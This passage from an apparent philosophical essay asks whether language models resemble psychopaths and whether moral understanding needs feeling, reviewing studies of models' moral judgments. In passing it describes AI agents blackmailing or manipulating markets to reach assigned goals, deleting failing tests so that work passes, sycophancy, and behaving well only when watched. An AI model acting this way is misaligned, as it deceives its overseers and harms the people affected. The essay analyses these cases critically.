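| Baxter | The ability to recognize the reasons that other people's interests provide | Exempt for failing to act on those reasons, if his deficits are severe |
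| Brink | The ability to tell right from wrong and to behave accordingly | Probably responsible, on present evidence |
| Levy (2014) | An act with enough moral content | Much less blame than others, and sometimes none |
| Mitigating view | Some understanding of the act and some control over it | Partly responsible |
| Watson | For attributability, an act that expresses character; for accountability, the ability to understand moral demands | Cruel but not accountable |
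| Nelkin | The ability to understand moral reasons, for both cruelty and accountability | Neither cruel nor accountable |
| Finlay | Knowledge of the facts that make the act wrong, and no excusing false beliefs | Blameworthy when he knows those facts, though perhaps not punishable |
| Scanlon, Smith and Talbert | An act that expresses the judgment that others' interests don't count | Blameworthy, and a fitting target of resentment |

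## Whether language models fit the description of the psychopath

Any excuse that a psychopath like John has applies to a language model only if the model lacks what he lacks. Step 3 of the argument is the claim that it does, because AI systems give correct moral verdicts without moral understanding. The psychopath philosophers describe can say what is wrong and can probably explain why, but he gives other people's interests little or no weight and has a history of misconduct. Researchers can look for each of these features in language models. So far the resemblance is uneven, and some of the models' failures are not psychopathic.

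### Nerantzi's comparison

Nerantzi argues that psychopaths and AI agents both lack moral emotions and are instrumentally rational, meaning that they can find suitable means to their ends. She calls them "amoral calculators". An agent is frightening only if it has both properties. A person without moral emotions who was bad at getting what he wanted would mostly be a nuisance, and many people who are good at getting what they want are kind.

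Nerantzi adds that psychopaths and AI systems can both fake empathy. Psychologists usually divide empathy into recognizing what another person feels, sharing the feeling, and being moved to respond. Psychopaths tend to be good at recognizing feelings, which helps them manipulate people, but poor at sharing them. Some AI systems can also infer emotions from speech, facial expressions or heart signals. A customer-service chatbot may detect anger in a customer's wording and produce a soothing reply. Nerantzi says the chatbot doesn't share the customer's anger, because it can't be angry.

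"Faking" may be too strong a word for a chatbot's soothing reply. A psychopath who pretends to be sorry usually wants something, but a printed sympathy card expresses a feeling it doesn't have without pretending. The chatbot's reply could be like the card, or it could be part of a strategy, and we can't tell which from the reply alone.

Nerantzi compares subclinical psychopaths, who are callous but can plan, with the "rational agent" of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook. This agent is an AI system that acts to achieve the best expected outcome, given goals that people have assigned to it. It will blackmail a chess opponent if its goal is to win and blackmail would work, and it will manipulate digital markets if its goal is to make money in them. She also likens both the psychopath and the AI to *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational and self-interested person of economic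 theory.

Besides the lack of proven sentience, Nerantzi concedes two further differences between AI agents and psychopaths. AI agents can select actions but can't reconsider the goals people gave them, so they are autonomous only in a thin sense. They also lack moral emotions for a different reason. Psychopaths are the kind of being that can have such emotions, but something has gone wrong, whereas she thinks AI agents never had the capacities these emotions require. She still considers the analogy useful, because the debates about responsibility depend on whether moral emotions are missing, not on why.

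Another difference is a bigger problem for Nerantzi's account. She describes both psychopaths and AI agents as calculating their own interest, but the textbook agent pursues goals that somebody else chose. Unlike a psychopath, it puts itself first only if its assigned goal requires that. Its closest human counterpart may be a fixer who does whatever his employer wants and never asks who will get hurt. He is dangerous too, but how dangerous depends largely on his employer.

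Part of her evidence about psychopaths is also mistaken. She cites Blair's 1995 experiment as showing that psychopaths treat moral wrongs as breaches of convention, but they mostly treated breaches of convention as moral wrongs. The studies she cites on their lack of affective empathy don't depend on that experiment.

### Whether a chat assistant is a textbook agent

Developers train a chat assistant in two stages, rather than writing down a goal and having the system search for the best way to achieve it. They first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. In the second stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. According to *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, this stage has brought models' answers closer to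 human values, especially on moral questions. It has also encouraged sycophancy, in which a model gives people answers they will like instead of true ones.

Developers also have more than one aim. *Governing AI through character*, a study of what the AI company Anthropic has published about its assistant Claude, notes that terms such as "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" can conflict in a single case. Anthropic's texts leave Claude some discretion, including to refuse harmful requests. An assistant that refuses to help a user blackmail his chess opponent, for example, is not maximizing the user's chances of winning.

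A defender of the textbook picture could reply that the assistant is maximizing something else, such as the approval of the people who rated its answers. But people can describe almost any behavior as maximizing something after the fact, so the description is informative only if it predicts what the assistant will do when seeking approval conflicts with acting decently. Sycophancy is some evidence that the assistant sometimes puts approval first, but it doesn't show that approval is its only goal.

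The textbook picture fits language models better when people use them as agents, which work on a task for hours with little supervision. An agent told to make a piece of software pass its tests could repair the software, or it could delete the tests that fail. Nerantzi's worry applies directly to deleting the tests, because the agent would have achieved the stated goal in a way nobody wanted. Her account is therefore a better guide to how such agents can go wrong than to what language models are in general.

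### Giving the right verdicts

Eyal Aharoni, who ran the sorting study of offenders, later tested a language model on stories from the same research. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. A machine passes an ordinary Turing test if judges can't tell its answers from a person's. In the moral version, all the questions are about right and wrong.

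The researchers chose ten stories. Five were about moral wrongs, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five were about breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. They asked 68 undergraduates in a philosophy course to explain why each act was or wasn't wrong, and kept the best answer for each. They gave the same task to GPT-4, then the most powerful model behind ChatGPT, and kept its first answer to each story.

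Then 286 American adults compared the answers in pairs without knowing where they came from. Only seven guessed that any of the writing was not human. Participants tended to find GPT-4's answers more intelligent, rational, fair and trustworthy, and they thought the author more virtuous and a better person. They saw no difference in compassion. The preference was consistent but modest. Averaged over all the qualities, the typical participant favored GPT-4 in about 1.4 more of the ten pairs than they favored the student.

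The researchers then told participants that a computer had written one answer in each pair and asked them to identify it. Between 58% and 82% chose correctly, depending on the story, so GPT-4 failed the test in its original form. Participants may have recognized GPT-4's answers partly because they were better, though most mentioned word choice and length.

In its explanation of the robbery, GPT-4 cited the threat to the victim's life and the violation of his right to safety. Blair's psychopaths tended to say less about victims' welfare than other patients did, so on this point the model resembled the comparison group rather than the psychopaths.

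The researchers measured what readers preferred, not whether GPT-4 can tell moral wrongs from conventional ones, though half of the stories involved moral wrongs and half conventional ones. They didn't ask GPT-4 whether the robbery or the T-shirt would be acceptable if someone in authority allowed it. A correct answer would be weak evidence anyway. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, language models have in effect memorized the internet, including the standard moral test questions and experts' commentary on them. A model may therefore have been trained on the article that explains what a good citizen would say about talking in class, whereas Blair's patients had to work it out.

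Later studies of moral advice had similar results to Aharoni's. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 experiment by Dillion and colleagues in which people rated the moral reasoning of GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, as slightly more moral, trustworthy and correct than that of ordinary Americans or an expert ethicist. The claim that language models usually give acceptable verdicts is at least as well supported as the same claim about psychopaths.

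### Inferring good will from intelligence

The people who thought GPT-4's answers came from "a better person" judged character from a few sentences of competent prose. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine experiments on this kind of inference, with 3,895 participants. In some of them, people in the UK read about an imaginary AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. The researchers told them that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those goals were.

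Participants still expected a more intelligent agent to know more about moral norms, which is reasonable. They also expected it to care more about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair, although nothing in the definition supported this. In one experiment, participants read that a breakthrough had made OmegaAI or Tom far more intelligent. Ratings of moral motivation rose by about 1.07 standard deviations for the AI and 0.56 for Tom. This difference between the AI and Tom disappeared in another experiment, which asked people directly how much the breakthrough would change each trait.

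Myers and Everett compare this with psychopathy. A highly intelligent psychopath may predict and match other people's moral judgments without sharing their commitment to them, so this skill is no reason to trust him. They accept that more capable models currently tend to agree better with human moral intuitions. But they attribute this to the effort developers put into safety training, and a company could build a capable model without it.

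Newspapers that call AI systems psychopaths are reading a character into the machine, as people do when they find it warm. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, coin the phrase "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind behind text that merely resembles the products of human thought, much as people see faces in clouds. They add that this doesn't make every psychological description of an AI system mistaken. But an impression of warmth or coldness needs evidence beyond the impression itself.

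### Performance and competence

In 2026 the philosopher Joshua May and researchers from Google DeepMind and other institutions published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing whether language models are morally competent. It distinguishes moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them *because of* morally relevant considerations. Earlier tests tended not to separate the two. A model that gave the right answer about a robbery because it recognized a famous example would perform well without showing competence.

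According to UAB Reporter, the roadmap recommends testing models with new questions, so that they can't recall the answers. Testers should also change the wording and format, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or open-ended. Most importantly, testers should vary both details that matter morally and details that don't. For example, lying to your wife is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning her surprise party. A competent model should change its verdict when the party is mentioned, but not when only the day of the week changes.

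This is close to how Hills's account suggests testing people, by changing the case and asking again. Passing would be good evidence of the six abilities she describes, but weaker evidence of appreciation, because Dishaw's hedge fund manager could pass too. May himself doubts that current systems have even moral competence, though he thinks future ones might.

Schröder and colleagues ran a test of roughly this kind. They took 30 one-sentence descriptions of behavior from earlier psychological research and changed a few words in each, or in one case a single letter, so that the meaning changed a great deal. They had 374 Americans rate either the original or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave both versions to four language models. The table shows some of the average ratings from people and from GPT-4o-mini.

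| Original act | Altered act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | Campaigning to free rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | Cutting off an elder's beard to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Paying debts before buying things for oneself | Paying debts before buying food for one's children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
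| Finding an expensive briefcase and looking for its owner | Finding an expensive briefcase and looking for its key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |

GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated with people's at 0.99 on the original sentences but at 0.53 on the altered ones. People's ratings changed by an average of 2.2 points between the two versions, and the model's by 0.42. The model did react to some changes, rating traps for rats less harshly than traps for stray cats. The other models' ratings also changed less than people's, though a version of Llama 3.1 and Centaur, a model trained on the results of psychology experiments, did better than the two GPT models.

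If a student gave these answers, we would conclude he had not read the questions. But the experiment has limits. Some of the altered sentences are bizarre, such as one about closing an elevator door on an elderly mosquito, and people disagreed widely about how to rate them. More importantly, all four models were old or small by the standards of 2026, and models have improved so much since that we can't assume current ones would make the same mistakes.

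GPT-4o-mini seems to have missed the facts that mattered, though the result might be different today. A psychopath understands the facts well but is unmoved by them. Nobody has suggested that he can't tell a campaign to free the innocent from a campaign to free the guilty. The model is more like the man in Semler's example who knows that pain counts against an act but often doesn't notice that anyone is in pain.

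### Noticing what matters

Real situations aren't described in single sentences with the important fact near the end. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could find the morally relevant facts for themselves. They asked six models from 2024 and early 2025 to list the relevant features of a case, weigh them, explain why each one mattered, reach a conclusion and identify anything else they would need to know. Members of the public did the same, and several hundred other people compared the answers in pairs.

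The first experiment used 12 cases from published research, and every model did at least as well as the public on every question. For the second, the researchers wrote 12 new cases based on realistic stories, took out words that would signal a moral issue, and left in plenty of irrelevant detail. On these cases, three of the six models did significantly worse than the public at picking out what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's performance fell the most. The researchers' statistical model implies that judges would prefer Claude's list of what mattered to a member of the public's about 53% of the time in the first experiment and about 41% in the second.

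No model, however, differed significantly from the public in explaining why the features it had listed mattered or in drawing a clear conclusion from them. It is also unclear how well the judges could recognize moral skill, because they rated professional moral philosophers no higher than anyone else. Philosophers may have no advantage in everyday cases, or the judges may have been responding to style. Still, the results suggest that the models had done well on earlier tests partly because the test cases were tidy.

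*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviews 69 studies of language models' moral abilities published between 2020 and 2025. All but one of the studies asked for verdicts, and fewer than half asked for reasons. Only one required the model to pick out the relevant details from a raw stream of information.

The reasons a model gives may not be what produced its verdict. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a research group's overview of the field, describes a study by Samway and colleagues that covered more than 50 models and 640 variants of the trolley problem. Models appealed more often to duties and rights when they reasoned before answering, and more often to consequences when they explained an answer they had already given. People also rationalize their decisions afterwards, so this doesn't separate models from ordinary people, but it does make an eloquent explanation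 less valuable as evidence.

The same overview reports a study by Nunes and colleagues that comes nearer to the psychopath's profile. They asked GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 which moral values were important, and then asked them to judge particular acts. The first set of answers explained between 1% and 10% of the variation in the second, compared with between 17% and 38% in people. The researchers called this moral hypocrisy. The models seem to have held different values when asked about values in general than when asked about particular cases. However, both models are now several generations old, and the study examined only what they said, not how they acted.

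### Acting on the rules

Snoswell and colleagues write that language models' moral understanding far exceeds their moral behavior, which sounds much like the standard description of a psychopath. By "understanding" they mean a grasp of moral concepts and reasons, so their claim doesn't imply that models appreciate moral wrongs. They find the gap hopeful because, if a model can recognize good conduct, developers can use that ability to train it to behave better. Nobody has such a direct way to improve a psychopath's behavior. MINT Lab describes an early success with AI from 2021, in which Hendrycks and colleagues used a language model's moral knowledge to steer AI agents and cut their immoral behavior by 39% without making them worse at their tasks.

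*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* compares a model's verdicts with its actions. The researchers used stories like Jonathan Haidt's, about acts that break a taboo but seem to harm no one. The models they tested, which included GPT-5, condemned these acts a little less than people do. As with people, how bothersome an act seemed predicted the verdict better than how harmful it seemed. The researchers then let GPT-5 act on users' behalf and asked it to help with the acts it had condemned. It often helped, but it refused every time in a control case where the user announced a malicious purpose.

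The first result looks like knowing without caring, but the second doesn't, because a psychopath is supposed to be indifferent to the things that made GPT-5 refuse. Many decent people would also help a neighbor do something they find distasteful if it hurt nobody, because they consider it none of their business. GPT-5 may have called acts wrong while treating them in practice as merely unpleasant, which would be inconsistent but not callous.

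A more revealing test would use a rule that protects other people and give the agent something to gain by breaking it. An agent that could explain the rule but broke it anyway would fit Nerantzi's description of a system that does whatever achieves its goal. Good conduct would be harder to interpret because, as Brink observed, psychopaths often behave well when they know someone is watching. An agent's restraint would therefore be more informative if the agent could not tell that it was being tested.

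### A diagnosis that depends on a record

Cleckley inferred his patients' defect from their records, not from their conversation. Without such a record, a psychopath's fluent talk about morality would count as evidence that he understood it, as it would for anyone else.

Language models have no comparable record. Developers replace them every few months, and the new version may behave differently. Even a model's repeated mistakes don't mean what they would in a person. Cleckley's patient promised to reform and then stole again, knowing what she had promised. A chat assistant may also apologize for an error and make the same one the next day, but if it has kept nothing from the first conversation, it has not broken a promise as she did.

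A model's behavior may also not reflect a single character. MINT Lab reports a study by Yuan and colleagues in which leading models gave the same answer to a dilemma only 60–80% of the time when the researchers rephrased it. A psychopath's callousness shows up in his marriage, his job and his friendships, whatever words people use with him. A model that is scrupulous under one phrasing and careless under another may have no settled attitude to diagnose.

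Models also differ from one another. MINT Lab describes a study by Sachdeva and van Nuenen of more than 10,000 personal conflicts from Reddit, in which the posters asked whether they were in the wrong. Llama 2 blamed the poster in 79% of cases, while Claude Haiku cleared the poster in 87%. Both models are old, but a disagreement this large is a reason not to judge all language models by one of them.

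Training also makes the question harder to answer. Developers reward models for approved answers and, increasingly, for approved conduct, so a model may behave well for reasons that have nothing to do with the people it affects. But parents also praise children for sharing, and this doesn't show that those children can't grow up to care about others. A history of reward therefore doesn't settle whether a model treats someone's injury as a reason for what it does or has only learned what to do in cases that resemble its training. New and untidy cases can help to distinguish these possibilities, so the results of Kilov and colleagues are more informative than praise for a model's prose.

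On present evidence, language models don't always act on their moral verdicts, but that alone doesn't make them resemble psychopaths. Psychiatrists recognize psychopathy by persistent wrongdoing, and a model that helps with harmless acts it has condemned but refuses to help with malicious plans is a poor match for that description. Such a model might still lack moral appreciation, since neither good behavior nor good conversation proves that it has any. But the likeness to psychopaths can't establish that every language model lacks it. That claim needs an argument from something all the models have in common, usually that none of them feels anything.

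## Whether moral understanding requires feeling

People who think that no AI system understands morality usually think so because they believe AI systems feel nothing. The case of psychopaths seems to support this view, because it is natural to suppose that their lack of guilt and compassion explains whatever moral understanding they lack. If so, a system with no feelings at all should understand even less.

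This reasoning can go wrong in two ways. Something other than missing emotions might explain the gaps in psychopaths' moral understanding. And even if human beings need emotions to understand morality, other kinds of being might not. Similarly, people who lose their sense of smell may not notice a gas leak, but a gas alarm detects one without smelling it.

### Psychopaths, autistic people and empathy

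Philosophers first argued about this in the human case. Sentimentalists hold that moral judgment depends on emotion, while rationalists hold that it comes from reason. Shaun Nichols is a sentimentalist, but in his theory, as the philosopher Massimo Reichlin explains it, people judge acts by a body of rules and acquire the capacity for moral judgment through an emotional response of concern. Nichols argued against rationalism using evidence from psychopaths, who can reason but feel little concern, and from autistic children, who often have trouble working out what other people think but can be upset by other people's distress. Part of that evidence was Blair's finding about moral and conventional wrongs, which is now in doubt.

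Nichols also imagined Martians who are perfectly rational but have different emotions from ours. According to a discussion of his book published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, we could not say that these Martians were making an intellectual mistake, however much they appalled us. A language model is a little like these Martians, since it is clever and may have no emotions. But unlike them, it has learned from an enormous amount of text by people who have human emotions, so it could have picked up human norms second-hand.

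Jeanette Kennett (2002), in *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, used autism to defend the rationalist side. She argued against the common view that psychopaths are amoral because they lack empathy. Psychologists also describe autistic people as lacking empathy, yet autistic people are not amoral. Kennett concluded that the important difference is what she called "reverence for reason". Unlike psychopaths, many autistic people try to act on reasons that they would accept as valid for anyone in the same position. This is close to Immanuel Kant's view of morality. If Kennett is right, a being could be a moral agent without empathy.

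Her argument works only if psychopaths and autistic people lack the same thing, but they don't, as Bollard argues in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency* (2013). Cognitive empathy is the ability to represent what another person feels, while affective empathy means sharing the feeling to some degree. In one experiment Bollard describes, parents playing with their children pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. The autistic children were less likely to notice, but when the distress was obvious enough that they did, they responded emotionally and tried to comfort the parent as often as the other children. In another experiment, autistic participants had trouble telling from photographs what people were feeling, but once the researchers told them, they reacted about as strongly as anyone else. Psychopaths tend to be able to tell what others feel but share little of the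 feeling.

Elisa Aaltola infers that moral agency requires affective rather than cognitive empathy. Bollard similarly thinks affective empathy is a crucial part of autistic people's ability to act out of reverence for reason. But the whole comparison calls for some caution. Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020) questions whether autistic people lack moral empathy in the way philosophers routinely claim, and suggests that non-autistic people are often bad at empathizing with autistic people. *Fine Cuts of Moral Agency* starts from the observation that many autistic people clearly have moral understanding and are rightly held accountable.

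Most autistic people have plenty of feeling for others, so they can't show that moral understanding is possible without any. Psychopaths would show that moral understanding requires such feeling only if they had no other impairments.

### The trouble with using psychopaths as evidence

Psychopaths often seem to have impairments besides a lack of feeling. Paul Litton (2008) points to a wide range of deficits in how they govern themselves, and Semler uses this work to question Aaltola's inference. Maibom (2005) argues in *Moral unreason* that psychopaths' practical reason is impaired, so rationalists can explain their moral deficits as well as sentimentalists can. In *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?*, Kennett (2006) also finds the evidence compatible with rationalism.

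The man who robbed a gas station was indifferent to the attendant, but he also risked years in prison to avoid going home for his wallet. Someone who gives so little weight to his own future may give little weight to other people's interests for the same reason, and that reason might not be a lack of compassion.

Which explanation is right matters a great deal for AI. If psychopaths fail to appreciate moral wrongs because they can't keep hold of a plan or learn from punishment, an AI agent that plans well doesn't share this defect, and the comparison with psychopaths gives no reason to doubt its understanding. If the cause is missing emotions, the comparison is more worrying. The best people to study would be psychopaths who are cold but plan well, since they have only the emotional problem, but much of the research has been on offenders, who often have both.

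Coates (2017), in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, thinks the evidence points to emotion but denies that this refutes rationalism. He draws on the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who studied patients whose brain injuries had blunted their emotions. These patients could do well on tests of reasoning and still make disastrous decisions about their own lives. Coates argues that emotions are part of how we respond to reasons, so a psychopath's trouble could be both emotional and rational. This view is attractive for human beings, but Damasio's patients had human brains, in which emotion normally helps with decisions. A system with a different design may not need that help.

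In 2018 Maibom warned against drawing quick conclusions from psychopathy about the roles of empathy and decision-making in moral judgment. Extending such conclusions to machines requires a further leap, from people with reduced emotions to systems that may have none.

### Véliz's moral zombies

Some philosophers make the case about machines without relying on psychopaths at all, or at least without relying on them for the main point. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. It pulls its hand off a hot stove and screams, but it feels no pain. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether such a being could be a moral agent. Her moral zombies give to charity, protect the weak, betray their friends and threaten their enemies, all without ever feeling guilt, compassion, pleasure or pain. She thinks algorithms are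 already like this in some respects. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons and answer to others for what it does.
2. Acting for moral reasons requires understanding what it means to hurt or benefit someone, and caring about it.
3. Only a being that can feel pain and pleasure can understand this and care about it.
4. Moral zombies and algorithms can't feel pain or pleasure.
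5. So moral zombies and algorithms are not moral agents.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it is responding to her reason, because it has never felt pain. She also imagines a robot that offers to carry a person's heavy groceries. She says the strain in the person's arms isn't a reason for the robot, because it only has an instruction to help and doesn't know what aching arms feel like. She doesn't require experience of every kind of pain, since a person who has never given birth can still feel for a woman in labor. But for an AI that feels nothing, values would be "items on a list", perhaps each with a numerical weight.

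Véliz also says that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only reprogram it. This was a fair description of many systems in 2021, but language models now often change their answers when a user points out something they overlooked, and they refuse some tasks because of the harm to a third party. Véliz could still argue that the model has registered the new information without grasping what it would mean for anyone.

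Véliz considers the objection that algorithms fall short of moral agency only because they aren't intelligent enough yet. She replies that psychopaths are intelligent but don't appreciate morality, so intelligence doesn't guarantee moral agency. She also cites the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

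Psychopaths feel pain and pleasure, which seems to be a problem for a theory that bases moral agency on sentience. Véliz answers that sentience is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient. Moral emotions may also be necessary, and only a sentient being can have them. She adds that psychopaths may be less sentient than other people, because more callous psychopaths tend to tolerate more pain.

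The answer is consistent, but psychopaths support less of her case than they might seem to. They are good evidence that intelligence isn't enough for moral understanding, but they can't show that sentience is necessary, because they are sentient. At most they show that moral emotions are necessary, and only if their trouble with planning and self-control isn't the real explanation for their lack of moral understanding. The point about pain rests on a correlation, and tolerating pain well is very different from never having felt any.

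### Rodogno's comparison of "wrong" and "red"

In an argument that Semler discusses, Raffaele Rodogno holds that to use the concept of moral wrongness correctly, a person must be able to tell when certain emotions are appropriate, such as guilt after a betrayal. He compares this with the concept *red*, which he thinks depends partly on the experience of seeing red.

A blind woman with a device that gives her the light frequency of anything she touches could sort tomatoes by ripeness and draw most of the conclusions about colors that sighted people draw. Rodogno says she still couldn't grasp why certain colors go with happiness, tiredness or calm, because those connections depend on what the colors look like. Someone without moral emotions would similarly miss part of what "wrong" means.

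Semler makes three replies. First, Rodogno asks for too much, since it is implausible that the blind woman lacks the concept *red* altogether just because she can't make some inferences. Philosophers have long discussed Mary, an imaginary scientist who knows every physical fact about color but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. They disagree about whether she learns anything when she first sees red, but they assume she already had the concept. Second, Semler doubts that the inferences are beyond the blind woman. She can learn that blue calms people, and even how it does so in the brain, and she might guess that red suggests anger because fire and blood are red. Third, nobody has shown that a being without emotions would misuse the word "wrong", and a zombie, by definition, would use it exactly as we do.

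The reply about zombies will do little to persuade Rodogno, because using a word as other people do is not obviously the same as having the concept. The other two replies are better. The blind woman is also in a stronger position than the anthropologist who uses "wrong" in inverted commas, because her device responds to the light itself rather than to what people call red.

Denham suggests a different comparison, which gives feeling a more practical role. Some people with brain damage can no longer see what a picture shows. Such a person could work it out with a rule book that lists the shapes of trees, flowers and fruit bowls as coordinates on a grid. He might correctly conclude that a canvas shows a tree without ever seeing a tree in it. But the book would have to be very long to cover more than a few standard images. Denham, following Iris Murdoch, thinks moral features are similarly hard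 to cover with rules, so someone who doesn't respond to other people can't reliably tell what morality requires.

If so, an unfeeling judge should do well in familiar cases and badly in unusual or messy ones. Some of the language models that Kilov and colleagues tested did do worse when the cases became messier, but better training might have fixed this without giving them any new feelings. Denham's comparison is a reason to expect an unfeeling judge to have trouble, but it can't show that the trouble is permanent.

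### Semler's case for understanding without consciousness

Semler argues that a being could be a moral agent without any phenomenal consciousness. A being is phenomenally conscious if there is something it feels like to be in one of its states. She accepts that a moral agent needs access consciousness, which means that information is available to it for purposes such as memory and reasoning. A philosophical zombie has access consciousness, and a machine could have it too.

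An unfeeling delivery robot in Aleks's place could have Hills's six abilities. It could follow someone's explanation of why the shortcut is wrong and restate it in different words. It could infer that taking the shortcut is wrong from the fact that the woman would be injured, and make the same kind of inference about the builder and the people sitting in the yard. If someone told it only that Aleks or the builder would be acting wrongly, it could identify the injuries as the reason. Each ability is a matter of seeing how reasons and conclusions fit together, and Semler sees no need for the robot to feel anything.

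Semler thinks the robot could know enough about pain to work out its obligations, even though nothing has ever hurt it. She is answering the objection that, without that experience, it doesn't know what an injury is. She distinguishes a third-person concept of pain from a first-person one. You apply the third-person concept when you see that a stranger is in pain, since you don't feel his pain. The robot could likewise know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do, without knowing what pain feels like. Semler adds that nobody possesses every part of any concept.

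None of this shows that the robot would appreciate the wrong. The hedge fund manager could explain very well why his plan was wrong and give the explanation no weight. But Semler also argues that an unfeeling being could treat a moral consideration as a reason. Suppose it believes that helping a stranger is right and wants to do what is right. If it then helps the stranger, it acts for a moral reason. Wanting something doesn't have to involve a feeling. Semler's example is Thea, who wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard. She need not feel anything to want it. Her desire consists in what it leads her to do when she also believes there is a marker in the drawer.

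This is a problem for Véliz, who follows David Hume in thinking that beliefs alone can't move us to act. Many Humeans now identify desires by what they do, not by how they feel. Even if Hume was right, an unfeeling robot could have desires of that sort, including the desire that other people do well. Semler suggests it might even have fewer selfish desires than we have, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying them. People also sometimes do their duty without feeling its pull, and we don't conclude that they weren't responding to reasons.

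Véliz would say that a number on a list can affect a robot's decisions without the robot valuing anything. She may be right about a short list that somebody else wrote and the robot can't question. That objection is harder to make against a system that notices considerations nobody listed, weighs them differently as the details change, and gives up something it would otherwise pursue. Such a system would be doing much more than the hedge fund manager does, even if it felt nothing.

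Semler's final example is a zombie that has hurt someone. It knows that it acted wrongly and can explain why. It also sees that it owes the victim something, and offers compensation. It lacks only the knowledge of what being hurt feels like, and Semler finds it unclear why this gap should matter so much, given everything else the zombie understands. But the example is less neutral than it looks, because it assumes that the zombie *knows* it acted wrongly, which Véliz would deny.

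Semler concedes that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim that such a being is possible is partly speculative. She doesn't say that today's language models qualify. She concludes, more modestly, that the burden of proof falls on those who think consciousness is necessary. They have to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and why having felt pain would help with morality more broadly. The second point is hard to explain for wrongs that need not cause pain. If a man secretly reads a friend's diary and the friend never finds out, it isn't obvious how having felt pain helps the man understand why he shouldn't have done it.

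### Whether some experience of pain is necessary

Véliz can reply that even a little experience of pain lets a being imagine other pains, but that a being that has never felt anything has no experience from which to imagine them.

Semler doubts that we understand other people by building on our own experience in this way. If Mel tells someone with depression that she knows what he is going through because she has been sad, he may reasonably object. People who have never been refugees can understand why it matters morally that someone is one. We have no idea what it is like to be an octopus, yet we can see that making one suffer would be wrong. Semler also quotes the philosopher Lidal Dror, who argues that what matters is *that* someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, "rather than what exactly the hurt feels like".

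All the people in these examples have felt something, as Semler acknowledges. The examples show that a person can understand a wrong without having had the particular experience involved, but not how much someone with no experiences at all would understand. Mel's sadness may not be enough for her to understand depression, but it might still be part of how she understands that depression is bad.

A few people are born unable to feel physical pain. They can learn why it is wrong to burn someone, so moral understanding doesn't seem to require physical pain. But they still feel fear, grief and disappointment, which could serve as Véliz's starting point. No human being could provide a clean test of whether moral understanding requires any feeling, because a person with no experiences would be unconscious.

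The best argument for Véliz's view is that an explanation of why something is wrong can end in something we know by feeling it. An ordinary person who is asked why it is wrong to burn people will say that it hurts. If asked why that matters, she may have nothing to add, but she knows from her own experience what pain is. The robot can say that people hate pain, try to avoid it and call it bad, but it knows all this from outside, like Grimm's student with the proof or Sliwa's layman with the diagnosis.

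It is reasonable to think that a being without feelings would have an incomplete understanding of suffering, but it is hard to say how serious the gap is. Semler relies on Sliwa's point that one capacity can make up for another. A robot without feelings might understand less about why pain is bad but more about who will be hurt, how badly and for how long. A doctor who has never been seriously ill can still understand very well why she shouldn't neglect her patients. A being without feelings might likewise have some moral understanding, and nobody has shown exactly how much a moral agent needs.

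### Moral appearances

In 2010, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argued that if morality depends on emotions, robots can't be fully moral, because they lack consciousness, mental states and feelings. He said a robot that merely followed rules would be "psychopathic" and probably dangerous. But he thought we might one day build robots that learn to appear emotional and moral. He found this less troubling than it sounds because we can't look into one another's minds, so human morality relies on appearances too.

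We rely on appearances as evidence of something else. If a friend apologizes with tears in her eyes, remorse is usually the best explanation, but if we learn that she rehearsed the tears, we stop trusting them. Psychopaths are the standard example of misleading appearances. A robot designed to appear sorry gives us even less reason to infer remorse, since we already know another explanation for its behavior.

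In *Psychopathic Killer Robots!*, Novelli proposes instead that a machine's moral competence could be evidence that it has feelings. Novelli thinks psychopaths' weaker feelings show in how they talk. One of Robert Hare's subjects said that his mother worked too hard and that he was going to make things easier for her. Asked about the money he had stolen from her, he said he still had some hidden away and that when he got out it would be party time. Another thought his murder victim had benefited by learning a lesson about life. If people need the right feelings to talk sensibly about morality, a machine that reliably does so may have them too.

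When Novelli was writing, in about 2018, machines failed the test badly. Novelli gives the example of a Google chatbot from 2015 that, when asked what was immoral, answered "the fact that you have a child." Language models now discuss morality at least as well as most people, so Novelli's test would count in favor of their having feelings. Novelli saw that success would have awkward consequences. Armies want robots partly to keep soldiers out of danger, and hospitals might want robot doctors that never need rest. If those machines could feel, people would have to consider the machines' welfare too.

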